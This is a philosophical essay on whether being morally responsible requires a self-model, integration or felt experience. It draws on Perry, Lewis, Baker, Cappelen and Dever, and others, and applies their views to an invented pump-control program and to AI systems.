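# Does Moral Responsibility Require a Unified First-Person Point of View?

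## What a first-person point of view is, and what it means to be responsible

Moral responsibility is the relation between agents and their conduct that makes praise or blame for that conduct appropriate. Most philosophical writing about it concerns adult humans, who normally have a first-person point of view. They think of their actions as their own, their beliefs and aims mostly fit together, and they feel things. Many philosophers and scientists hold that the mind constructs the self at the centre of this point of view rather than finding it. If they are right, it is unclear whether an agent needs such a self to be held responsible.

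In an invented case, a water company uses a planning program to run its pumps as cheaply as possible. On a night of heavy rain, the price of electricity jumps, and the program switches off the pumps that keep a road underpass dry. It forecasts that the underpass will flood within the hour, but its goal covers only cost and supply, so the forecast doesn't affect its plan. A driver drowns. The program has a detailed model of pipes, pumps, weather and prices, but the model doesn't represent the program itself. At the inquiry, some people blame the engineers who wrote the goal and the managers who approved it. Others ask whether the program is also to blame, since it picked the plan, and are told that there is nobody in there to blame.

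### Three things the phrase can mean

"Nobody in there" might mean that the program does not represent itself as itself. When a person thinks "I am doing this", she has a first-person (or *de se*) representation, which is a thought about herself as herself and not merely about someone who happens to be her. A self-model is less demanding, since it is any representation of itself that a system uses to predict or guide its own behaviour.

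The reply might instead mean that the program lacks integration, the degree to which an agent's beliefs, values and plans are available to one another when it acts. Or it might mean that the program has no single stream of felt experience. Philosophers call felt experience phenomenal consciousness, and a state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. They distinguish it from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not anything is felt. The pump program's forecast is available to its planner, which partly meets the definition of access consciousness but doesn't show whether the program feels anything.

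Self-representation, integration and felt experience can each occur without the others. *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) describes a four-legged robot that Bongard and colleagues built in 2006. The robot starts with very little information about its own shape. It makes a random movement, records its sensor readings, and generates fifteen candidate models of its body that might explain them. Then it makes whichever movement the models disagree about most, and uses the result to improve them. Once they converge, it plans its walk with the most accurate one. When it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and learned to limp. The robot therefore has a self-model, which Metzinger takes to be entirely unconscious. It has no beliefs and values to integrate, and for part of each cycle its models contradict one another. It is open to dispute whether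 a body model like this amounts to a thought about oneself as oneself. But Newen (2018), who believes in a more robust self than Metzinger does, also leaves room for self-representation without conscious experience in *The Embodied Self, the Pattern Theory of Self, and the Predictive Mind*.

A chess program has integration, because everything it has computed about the position bears on its next move. But it does not represent itself and, as far as anyone has reason to think, it has no experience.

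In *Précis*, Metzinger (2005) describes a minimal form of felt experience without a self, "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness", in which one unified world is present now and there is no one in it. He holds that selfless experience does occur, for example in some mystical states. This case separates experience from integration less cleanly, because on his theory felt contents are always available to attention and the control of action, so phenomenal consciousness comes with some access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness does not require concepts or language, though, so a creature could have it with very few values and plans to integrate.

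Ordinary people can have conflicting attitudes and still be unified in other senses. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, discusses a man who is afraid of spiders but sincerely says that they are not dangerous. His attitudes conflict, but he can ascribe both to himself with the word "I", and nothing suggests that his experience has split in two.

### How a mind could construct a self

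Metzinger holds that "no such things as selves exist in the world". Organisms do exist, and some of them run self-models. When a person wakes up, her brain starts a conscious self-model because it now has a body to coordinate. This model is what Metzinger calls transparent, meaning that introspection has no access to the earlier stages of processing that produced it. She therefore does not experience it as a model, and its content seems to be her.

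Part of his evidence comes from experiments that alter the model. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter hides one of the subject's hands and strokes it in time with a visible rubber hand. The subject starts to feel the strokes in the rubber hand, and when she tries to point to her hidden hand, her reach drifts towards the rubber one. Vilayanur Ramachandran worked with a patient, Philip, whose missing left arm felt present but frozen. When a mirror showed his right hand's reflection where his left hand would have been, Philip felt the phantom arm move. It froze again when he closed his eyes. These experiments are good evidence that the brain computes which body parts are "mine" from whatever evidence it has. They are weaker evidence about the self as a whole, since a subject who takes a rubber hand for her own still has no doubt that she is the one feeling the strokes.

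Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity can be used to predict when the chair will tip over, but it has no mass or colour, only a position. If someone sticks chewing gum on the handle of a water jug, the jug's centre of gravity jumps to a new spot without crossing the space between. Even if an engine's centre of gravity followed exactly the path of one iron atom in the crankshaft, it would be a mistake to say that it was that atom. Dennett thinks a self is the same sort of abstraction, which people use to organise their interpretations of human behaviour, including their own.

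Dennett argues that a fictional character doesn't need a real self to invent it. He imagines a novel-writing computer, which he stipulates is not conscious, whose novel begins "Call me Gilbert." He then puts the computer on wheels, gives it a camera, and has the story track what happens to the machine. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit with one in the story. If someone locks the robot in a closet, it calls for help. Gilbert is now the natural protagonist of the robot's life, although no self wrote him. Dennett argues that human brains do something similar, because a mind is a bundle of partly independent systems that communicate badly, and people cover the gaps by telling one coherent story. Where a person's behaviour makes much better sense as the story of two characters, Dennett is willing to count two selves in one body.

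Metzinger and Dennett disagree about where to look for a constructed self. A self-model in Metzinger's sense is a process with causes and effects, so engineers could in principle inspect the pump program to find out whether it has one. Dennett thinks searching a brain for the self is a category mistake, and he would presumably say the same about searching the program's code. On his account, whether the program has a self depends on whether a story with a central character is the best way to make sense of what it does.

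On both accounts the self can still have effects, just as a person can go bankrupt even though money exists only because people treat it as money. In *Artifactual selves* (2016), Dennett puts the self in the same class as dollars, poems and software, and denies that it is an illusion. Newen makes a related point against Metzinger. If constructs of the brain were fictions, the table Newen sits at would be a fiction too, since his experience of it is also a construct of his brain. Yet when a brain constructs a table, there is almost always a table. Newen adds that someone who says "I am hungry" cannot be talking about a self-model, because models do not get hungry. The table argument shows that something constructed need not be fictional, but it does not address Metzinger's other reason for doing without selves, which is that organisms and their self-models already explain everything that needs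 explaining.

This dispute matters less than one might expect. Metzinger denies that selves exist but accepts that self-models do, and he thinks that people rely on these models to take another person's perspective, to feel empathy and to have a sense of responsibility. Someone who accepts his account can still ask whether an agent without a self-model could be to blame for anything.

### Kinds of responsibility

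"Responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated them in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he claimed the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane. The courts held him criminally and civilly responsible, and he was morally responsible for many deaths. Hart sorted these uses into role-responsibility, causal responsibility, capacity-responsibility and liability-responsibility.

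Storms can be causally responsible for things, and so can the pump program, but the disagreement in this inquiry is about capacity and culpability. Capacity consists of the standing abilities that make something the kind of agent that can be responsible at all. Hart, whom Gardner (2008) discusses at length in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, had in mind the abilities to understand what law or morality requires, to reach decisions about it, and to act on those decisions. Culpability is blameworthiness for a particular act, given that the agent has the capacity. It is close to the moral version of Hart's liability-responsibility.

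In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. If she is a sane adult, she has the capacity for responsibility but isn't culpable, because her ignorance excuses her. A toddler who flips the same switch lacks that capacity, so philosophers call him exempt from blame rather than excused.

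Gardner thinks the basic capacity for responsibility is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, which means offering a justification or an excuse. The explanation need not be good, but it must cite something as a reason, and "the wind blew me sideways" cites only a cause. Babies and small toddlers cannot explain themselves in this way. Children begin to when they learn to ask "why?" and to expect the question in return, and Gardner remarks that they acquire a sense of themselves at the same stage. If so, self-representation and the capacity for responsibility develop together in human children, which may suggest that one requires the other but does not show it. Gardner also argues that no law can confer the capacity. A legislature could instruct courts to treat babies as responsible agents, but this would be a legal fiction. By the same reasoning, a statute making the pump program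 liable would not settle whether anyone can properly blame it.

Culpability has a further complication, because blame may not be one thing. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguished three kinds of responsibility, and he developed the theory in *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015). In the attributability sense, an act expresses the agent's own attitudes or character. An answerable agent is one whom others can properly ask for its reasons. An accountable agent is one whom others can properly blame, sanction or ask to make amends. Talbert (2016), reviewing the book, sets out the abilities that Shoemaker attaches to each:

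| Kind | What others assess | What the agent needs | Typical responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributability | Character | Cares and commitments that its acts express | Admiration, disdain |
| Answerability | Judgement | The ability to weigh reasons for an act against reasons for not doing it | Approval, disapproval |
| Accountability | Regard for others | The ability to take up another person's perspective, in thought or feeling | Gratitude, anger |

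Shoemaker based the theory on people who seem responsible in some ways but not others. A psychopath's cruelty can merit disdain, but if he is seriously impaired in seeing other people's interests as reasons, he is not answerable for ignoring them, and he is not a fitting target for anger meant to make him understand what he did. Shoemaker argues that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable without being answerable. It may be inappropriate to criticise their moral judgement, but it can be fair to demand that they feel what they have done.

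Talbert doubts that blame always makes such a demand. People are angry at the dead, and at committed Mafiosi whom they never expect to persuade. If that anger is a form of blame, some blame requires less of its target than Shoemaker supposes. Smith makes a more basic objection. She argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is just answerability where someone has violated an obligation to others. The man with the spiders is answerable for his fear and for his belief, and in her view his irrationality is not a further thing for which he must be responsible in some other sense.

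This disagreement matters here because on Shoemaker's view, but not on Smith's, an agent without a first-person point of view could qualify for one kind of moral responsibility and not another. Ordinary cases support Shoemaker, at least on the difference between having to answer for something and being blamed for it. In Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a driver hits a parked car because his steering failed without warning. The parked car's owner can still expect an explanation from him, but once she has heard it she has no grounds for blame.

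### Control, knowledge and reasons

Philosophers often analyse culpability in terms of two conditions, control and knowledge. In Duff's example, a visitor walking down a hall knocks over a Ming vase and breaks it. If a running child had just crashed into him, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind the door he was opening, and he could not have expected it there, he lacked knowledge. Either way, he helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame for it. Hart's version of the conditions was a cognitive capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and a volitional capacity to direct one's behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this idea back at least to Aristotle.

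Many philosophers now explain the relevant control as reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and adjust conduct to them. The most influential account comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Someone acting under hypnosis would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it, so he may not be responsible. A responsible agent need not respond to every good reason, but the process that produces her action must show an understandable pattern. If one reason is enough to change her mind, a stronger reason of the same kind must be enough too. The pattern must also include some moral reasons.

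The pump program does badly by this standard, but not because it lacks a self-model. It had control of the pumps and, in a thin sense, knowledge of the flood. A small drop in the electricity price would have changed its plan, but it would have kept the plan however many drivers were in the underpass. That makes it a poor test of whether a point of view matters. A better test would be a program that has no model of itself but weighs people's safety and revises its plans when someone points out a danger.

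Nothing in the control and knowledge conditions, as philosophers usually state them, mentions a first-person point of view. Anyone who thinks that culpability requires one must show either that it is hidden inside control, knowledge or capacity, or that it belongs on the list as an extra condition. There are three versions of that claim, one for each meaning of the phrase, and each might hold for some kinds of responsibility and fail for others:

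1. **Self-representation.** An agent can be culpable for an act only if it can represent itself, as itself, as the one doing it. The improved pump program would fail this condition.
2. **Integration.** An agent can be culpable only if its beliefs, values and plans are sufficiently available to one another when it acts. The improved pump program could pass, and some human beings might not.
3. **Felt experience.** An agent can be culpable only if it has a single stream of phenomenal consciousness. No inspection of the program's plans would show whether it passes.

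## The argument that a culpable agent must represent itself as the doer

The case for the first condition, self-representation, begins with ordinary mistakes about who is doing what. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but he never caught up. Then he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

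Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His belief was true, and it was about him, since he was that shopper. But it only led him to circle the counter again, looking for the shopper. He stopped when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess".

An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now", which picks out different things depending on who uses it, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in "I am making a mess" an essential indexical because the explanation of his behaviour fails without it. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped following the trail of sugar only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Replacing "I" with "he" and pointing to the person doesn't work either. Perry imagines mirrors at both ends of the counter, in which he sees a shopper trailing sugar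 and says, truly, "He is making a mess." The shopper is Perry, but this belief would make him speed up to catch the shopper.

Perry's solution is to separate what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess. But well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" share a state that leads each to check their own cart, even though each has a belief about a different person. On this view, the important feature of a *de se* thought is its role in producing behaviour.

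Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes the problem further by imagining two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every impersonal fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis therefore concludes that they lack the ability to ascribe the right properties to themselves, such as living on the tallest mountain.

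Lewis's story about knowledge can be extended to blame. Suppose the god on the coldest mountain knows that a thunderbolt from there is about to hit a village, and would hate to be the one who threw it. It seems harsh to blame him if he doesn't know that he is the thrower. It would also be harsh to blame Perry for his second lap, though perhaps not to blame him for failing to check his cart.

### Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's argument

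Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, use cases like these to find out what might stop an AI system from being a responsible agent. In outline, they argue:

1. A responsible agent must meet a control condition and an epistemic, or knowledge, condition.
2. Control requires the ability to detect morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. Nothing in principle prevents an AI system from having it.
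3. The epistemic condition requires awareness of four things: the consequences of the act, the alternatives to it, whether it is right or wrong, and the act itself.
4. An AI system can have beliefs, or states that work like beliefs, about the first three.
5. Awareness of the act must include awareness of oneself, as oneself, as the one performing it. This takes a *de se* representation.
6. So an AI system can be a responsible agent only if it can have *de se* representations.
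7. Whether it can depends on the correct theory of *de se* representation, which nobody has yet.

They argue for the second premise by saying that detecting a morally relevant feature does not require a special detector for it. People can tell that a swimmer needs help from her shouting and waving, which a machine can also detect.

For the fourth premise, they treat belief functionally, so that believing something means drawing inferences from it, being disposed to report it sincerely, and letting it guide action. The agent need not be thinking about it at the time. A driver on her usual route may be thinking about something else, but the positions of pedestrians and other cars still guide her steering, and people hold her responsible if she hits someone. They think the information must be readily available for reasoning and action, which makes the relevant awareness close to access consciousness.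 On this view, AI systems can easily have foresight and knowledge of alternatives, since they already predict the results of different options. Moral classification requires only a function from acts and circumstances to verdicts such as "wrong", which a system can adjust in response to feedback.

That last step is too quick, because a system could label acts correctly without understanding what is wrong with them. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already seemed able to express linguistic meaning, and that if responsible agents express moral meaning in the way speakers express linguistic meaning, it might be able to express moral meaning too. But someone can discuss a moral rule fluently and give it no weight when he acts, as Shoemaker's psychopath may do. Still, this would be a failure of reasons-responsiveness, and a system could fail in this way whether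 or not it represented itself.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise, which Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller support with the case of Marta. During an epidemic, the authorities hand out a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. Marta takes it and looks carefully in the mirror, but fails to see the change because the light in her room has just shifted. She knows that it is wrong to go out infected, and what the consequences could be. As she leaves for the cinema, a neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." She now believes that Marta is going out infected. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say that if she does not realise that she is the Marta he means, she is not responsible for going out infected. To be responsible, she would have to be able to think "*I* am going to the cinema with COVID-19".

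They also recast Lewis's gods as two robots, C3PO and R2D2, that know every impersonal fact about their environment, including that C3PO is naming events out loud while R2D2 is beeping. C3PO cannot work out from these facts that it is C3PO. Giving it a name or a tag would not help, because that would only add another impersonal fact.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's conclusion about AI systems depends on which theory of *de se* thought is correct. Some philosophers explain *de se* thought by appeal to conscious experience. If they are right, nobody can yet say whether an AI system could be responsible, because nobody knows what a system needs to be conscious. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller object that this explains one mystery by appeal to a bigger one. Sebastián's own theory ties basic *de se* states to self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions for their own survival, and he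 and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself.

If a *de se* thought is a state that leads its owner to check its own cart, as on Perry's account, then a tag might be enough, provided that the system used it in the right way. Suppose that whatever C3PO files under "C3PO" feeds directly into its control of its own speaker and legs, so that it goes quiet when it learns that C3PO is disturbing the neighbours. It would then be doing what Perry did when he stopped following the sugar. Someone who thinks that *de se* thought needs consciousness will deny that this is enough, but would have to say what the robot still can't do.

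The robots are also in a stranger position than most machines. Lewis discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a detailed description of the library and a biography of himself without learning where or who he is. But Lingens can see the shelves around him. If he reads that exactly one person is looking at shelves arranged this way, and that this person is Lingens, he can work out who and where he is. Lewis suggests that the gods may be unable to work out which god they are because they see every part of their world equally well. A robot with one camera in one place is more like Lingens. It could start from the camera's view, though it would still have to treat that view as its own.

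### Three stronger claims

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave open whether a machine could represent itself in the right way. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that no machine could. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Baker's Argument* sets out her reasoning in three premises:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines necessarily lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

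It follows that machines cannot be agents, and so cannot be culpable for acting. Baker bases the second premise on an account of intention in which intending something means being disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought like "I shall do A". She supports the third by arguing that no amount of third-person information compels a shift to first-person knowledge, while a machine has only information and rules for transforming it.

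In her later *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, Baker grants that a dog perceives the world from a point of view with itself at the centre, which she calls a rudimentary first-person perspective. But a dog does not think of itself as the subject of its experience. A person can think "I hope that I won't be late", using the second "I" to attribute a first-person thought to herself. Baker calls this capacity a robust first-person perspective. Reichlin, in *First-Person Morality and the Role of Conscience*, quotes her as writing in 2013 that "nothing can be a moral agent without a robust first-person perspective".

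A dog that scratches at the door seems to intend to get out, which counts against the claim that every intention requires a thought about oneself as oneself. The 2013 claim is more plausible because it concerns moral agency, and hardly anyone thinks that dogs are morally responsible. Reichlin defends it by arguing that a person who asks what it would be right to do is asking what *she* should do, given her commitments and her relations with others. But he doubts that the line between the two perspectives is sharp. Within hours of birth, babies react more strongly when an experimenter touches their cheek than when they touch it themselves. They distinguish their own bodies from other people's long before they can say "I", and Reichlin thinks a robust perspective grows out of such abilities. If that perspective develops gradually in children, moral agency may too.

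Baker's third premise rules out machines, and the Texas A&M critic objects that she has too narrow a picture of them. She seems to imagine a programmer trying to write a first-person perspective into the code, but machines can also learn from sensors, evolve through mutation and selection, and write programs that their makers didn't foresee. The critic thinks the real question is whether a first-person perspective is computable, meaning that it could result from small, precise steps of any origin. Nobody knows the answer, and the critic gives Baker the benefit of the doubt.

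Baker's conclusion about machines may not be justified, because the gap between third-person information and first-person knowledge exists for human beings too, as Perry's and Lewis's cases show. Lingens, Perry's amnesiac lost in a library, could read forever without being compelled to conclude "I am Lingens". He can bridge the gap because he also perceives the world from a position within it. The gap can therefore show that machines are worse off than people only if machines are limited to third-person information. Baker also says she has "no doubt" that something in her brain makes her first-person thoughts possible and that natural selection produced the capacity for them. She would need a further reason to think that a process in a brain can do this and a process in a machine cannot.

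In *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, Farina (2022) builds on Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller. She imagines Eva throwing a cricket ball at a shop window. If Eva isn't aware that she is the one throwing it, the link between her deliberation and her action is broken, so what she thought while deliberating no longer matters. If asked why she threw the ball, she would say that she didn't. Farina concludes that moral responsibility requires "agential self-awareness", the awareness of oneself as the agent while acting.

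She then argues that this awareness presupposes a self that the agent can represent. She means the minimal self described in phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. This self is a sense of ownership, the sense that an experience is *mine*, which is present before any reflection. Since people normally have this sense about a living body, she suggests that artificial systems might get it from living bodies of their own. Her two examples are a swimming "ray" that followed light, which researchers made in 2016 from rat heart tissue and a gold skeleton, and xenobots, small swimming machines that others made in 2021 from frog skin cells.

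The case of Eva is good evidence that people excuse those who are unaware of what they are doing, but it is weaker evidence for a minimal self. Farina says that the minimal self does not entail consciousness, and later explains that she means reflective consciousness. But she argues that a sense of ownership presupposes the ability to sense, so the possibility of an artificial self depends on whether AI systems can have phenomenal consciousness. This argument depends largely on what she means by "sense". A garden lamp senses dusk, and nobody thinks it has experiences. If she means felt sensation, she has added a requirement that Eva's case does not support, since Eva's trouble is that she lacks information about what her arm is doing. There may be separate reasons to think that blame requires felt experience, but they need their own argument. The xenobots don't help much either. They respond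 to light, but so do cameras, and the fact that every animal with a sense of ownership is made of cells does not show that cells are necessary.

The most recent of these arguments is about language models. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, unlike a thermometer, whose reading means something only to the people who use it. The agent must also be capable of self-attributed action, which is taking its acts as its own and being answerable for them. Keshet argues that models built on the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, meet neither requirement.

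A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of anything. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a system that uses randomness cannot be an author, since someone who flips a coin to decide between two good job offers still chooses her job.

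The claim about self-attribution has much less support. Keshet states that these models lack a "unified perspective" from which to endorse or disavow their outputs, and that the computation behind each output involves no self-reference, but the description of the architecture establishes neither point. When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next step, so its later computation uses its earlier output. This does not show that the model represents the text as its own, but researchers can test whether it does. Saying that a model only predicts tokens does not settle the question, just as saying that a brain is only neurons firing does not settle whether a person knows what she is doing.

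Keshet also writes that "sampling is not used during training", and takes this to mean that models learn without generating anything for themselves or correcting it. This is true of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict human text, but not of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers train reasoning models this way, and Keshet says that the argument covers those models. The mistake removes one reason for being sure that models don't attribute actions to themselves, though it doesn't show that they do.

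Keshet's best evidence concerns behaviour. In one conversation a model may generate a statement that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding. This counts against its having commitments, but it is mainly evidence of poor integration. A system could be inconsistent in this way and still represent itself perfectly well, as many people do.

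Keshet also considers functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, and replies that matching inputs and outputs is not enough for meaning. Most functionalists would agree, because they care about the causal organisation inside the system. They would want Keshet to explain which internal role is missing.

### Acting without "I"

All these arguments assume that first-person thought does something for an agent that no other thought could do. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny this in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) and in a later draft, *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017). They argue that actions can have complete explanations in which no "I" appears.

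Cappelen and Dever give the example of François, who ducks under a table just before someone shoots at him. The usual explanation is that he believes that François is about to be shot, believes that he is François, and so concludes "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever leave out the last two steps. On their account, François ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks.

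Cappelen and Dever describe an "action inventory" to show how François's beliefs could move François's body, and not somebody else's, without any first-person thought. An agent has all sorts of intentions about who should do what, but it can perform only a limited range of actions, which make up its inventory. The agent acts when an intention matches one of these actions, and otherwise the intention has no effect. François may intend that the gunman drop his gun, but that isn't in François's inventory, whereas François's ducking is. The argument needs only one possible agent that works this way, and they do not claim that people do.

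In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a god causes every movement in the world. Whenever she sees that François believes François is in danger and wants François not to be, she moves him under the table. A less helpful god might wait until he also believed "I am François", but Cappelen and Dever see nothing defective in the helpful one. They also describe an absent-minded chief executive whose assistants monitor his brain and bring him a beer when he wants one. A critic could object that these examples only move the first-person thought to the god or the assistants. Cappelen and Dever answer that this makes no difference, because François and the executive still act without it.

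That answer is less convincing when the question is blame. If a god moves François's body, one may wonder whether François did anything. But an action inventory can work without a god, and many machines already work roughly this way. The pump program can switch its pumps on and off but can't affect the rain. It doesn't need a representation like "I control these pumps", because its plans contain only commands to those pumps.

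Cappelen and Dever argue that Perry's sugar case and Lewis's case of the two gods are instances of a more general problem, known as Frege's puzzle. A reader can believe that Mark Twain wrote a novel without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although they are the same man. In the same way, Perry could believe that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess without believing that John Perry was. A belief presents its object in a particular way, and the believer may not connect it with beliefs that present the same object differently. If Cappelen and Dever are right, "I" is one more way of presenting someone, and no more special than a name.

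A review of *The Inessential Indexical* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* accepts that many actions, even fairly complicated ones like working an unfamiliar fax machine, need no first-person thought, but the reviewer thinks deliberation does. When Margo decides to play tennis, she intends to do the playing herself. She could intend to get the philosopher Saul Kripke to release his unpublished papers, but it would be odd to say she intends to perform Kripke's act of releasing them. If intending is always first-personal, and only beings that can act intentionally can have obligations and be subject to sanctions, then obligations and sanctions depend on first-person thought.

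The example does show that an agent has to distinguish what it can do from what others can do. It is less clear whether it needs an "I" to do so. The pump program's planner marks "pump off" as an option and "heavy rain" as a forecast, which separates what the program controls from what it doesn't without representing the program itself. An agent that has to predict its own future behaviour or coordinate with agents like itself will probably need a self-model, but having one may not amount to thinking of oneself as oneself.

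In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs (2017) asks whether "we" could replace "I". Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, who want to be "hyper-married". They get brain implants that let each of them move the other's body as directly as their own. If Alfie's trousers catch fire and Bettie thinks "let's take these off", Alfie's hands start to move without her asking him. Each can also change the other's beliefs directly, as long as the other finds the reasons good. They share their evidence, and each lets the other make promises for both. Eventually neither needs to keep track of which of the two they are.

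The traditional test for intentional action gives an odd result in Alfie's case. G.E.M. Anscombe, whom Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also cite, noticed that someone who is asked why she is ringing a bell can reject the question by saying she didn't know she was ringing it. Alfie might say he didn't know that he, rather than Bettie, was the one doing something, but he could add that whichever of them it was, they were doing it for a certain reason. Roelofs argues that the act is then intentional. This also weakens the bell example as evidence for Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's fifth premise, because the ringer didn't know about any ringing and so wasn't wondering who was doing it.

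Alfie and Bettie had an "I" before their operation, but Roelofs argues that selfless agents need not start out with one. Roelofs imagines two AI systems, Alphex and Betex, that never have an "I", and tries to show that they could still exchange the promises that the arrangement requires. Neither knows which one it is, so each promises to act in a certain way if it is Betex, which leaves one of the promises empty. Roelofs is unsure whether this invalidates the other promise, but suggests that even a partly valid promise would make the next round more valid, much as children become responsible by practising.

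Roelofs leaves open whether agents need some more basic self-awareness that comes before concepts, and accepts that Alfie and Bettie together make up a further agent, for which their "we" works as an "I". The example therefore undermines the idea that each individual agent must know which individual it is, but it doesn't remove self-representation from agency altogether. If the couple knowingly poisoned someone, it would be a poor excuse for Alfie to say he didn't know whether he or Bettie had done it.

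### What Marta did not know

Marta seemed to have an excuse because she lacked a *de se* thought. Cappelen and Dever would say instead that she has made a mistake about identity, not realising that the neighbour's "Marta" and the woman on her way to the cinema are the same person. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller acknowledge in a footnote that the common reluctance to treat AI systems as moral agents may be unjustified if *de se* representation turns out not to be special.

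Her excuse survives this change of description, because not knowing who someone is can excuse people even when that someone is not themselves. Suppose Marta is healthy and gives a stranger a lift to the cinema. As they drive off, the neighbour shouts that Tomás is infected, but Marta doesn't know that her passenger is Tomás. She is no more to blame for driving him there than for going herself in the original story, and the ordinary knowledge condition explains why in both cases. It also explains the limits of the excuse. If Marta had never looked in the mirror, or had heard her own name and not bothered to wonder whether the neighbour meant her, she would be at least partly to blame, even though she never had the thought "I am infected".

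A defender of *de se* thought can point out that Marta's ignorance is hard to remedy without it. Telling her that the infected Marta lives at number twelve will help only if she knows that *she* lives at number twelve. This is Perry's point, and it seems correct for human beings. But it matters because people get a lot of information in the third person, from neighbours, letters and test results, and it doesn't affect what they do until they connect it with themselves. If an agent's belief that Marta was infected were enough to keep Marta at home, the agent would not need this extra step, and it would have no excuse for going out once it had heard the neighbour.

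The water company's improved pump program, which weighs people's safety but has no model of itself, is in this position for part of its work. Suppose it forecasts that switching off the pumps will flood the underpass, gives some weight to the danger to drivers, and switches the pumps off anyway to save money. It has no thought of the form "I am doing this", but that thought would have added nothing relevant to its decision, since its plan already connects the command with the flood. If the program has an excuse, it must be different from Marta's.

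The program could still end up like Marta. Suppose the company runs two such programs and an operator sends both a message that Controller B is about to flood the underpass. If the program is Controller B but cannot connect that name with the commands it is sending, it will carry on, much as Perry carried on round the counter. Here the lack of self-representation would excuse the program if it were the kind of thing that could be blamed. A label that its planner treated in the right way would solve the problem, and on Perry's account of *de se* thought, that label might count as a simple "I".

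Being answerable or accountable afterwards may take more than this. If someone asks the program "Why did you switch off the pumps?", it has to connect "you" with its record of the decision, though a reliable link to the right log might be enough for it to give its reasons. The Notre Dame reviewer mentions regret and shame, which are harder to have without a first-person thought. Many people who had nothing to do with the flood will wish the pumps had stayed on, but to regret switching them off as its own act, the program would have to represent the decision as something it did itself.

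## The argument that a culpable agent must be unified

A person can know that she is the one acting and still be wrong about why. In 2005, the psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to rate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. Some participants were told that the man was streetwise but had little formal education, and that the woman was educated but lacked street experience. For the others, the qualifications were swapped. Both groups thought the man was better qualified, and participants rated each qualification as more important when he had it.

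The participants met the first condition, self-representation, since they knew who was doing the rating, but some of them probably lacked integration. If they believed that a candidate's sex shouldn't matter, that belief had no effect on the preference behind their ratings. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy (2014) argues that people in this position are not to blame for the sexism of their choice.

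### Why Levy thinks blame requires awareness

Levy defends what he calls the consciousness thesis, which holds that an agent is responsible for an act only if she is conscious of the facts that make it good or bad, or of what she takes those facts to be. This is only a necessary condition. As Caruso notes in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015), Levy believes for separate reasons involving luck that nobody is ever responsible for anything.

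The argument starts from the global workspace theory of consciousness, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, the mind consists of many specialised systems, and most of what each one processes stays within that system. When information becomes conscious, the brain broadcasts it to all of them, so that the systems for planning, speech, memory and emotion can use it together.

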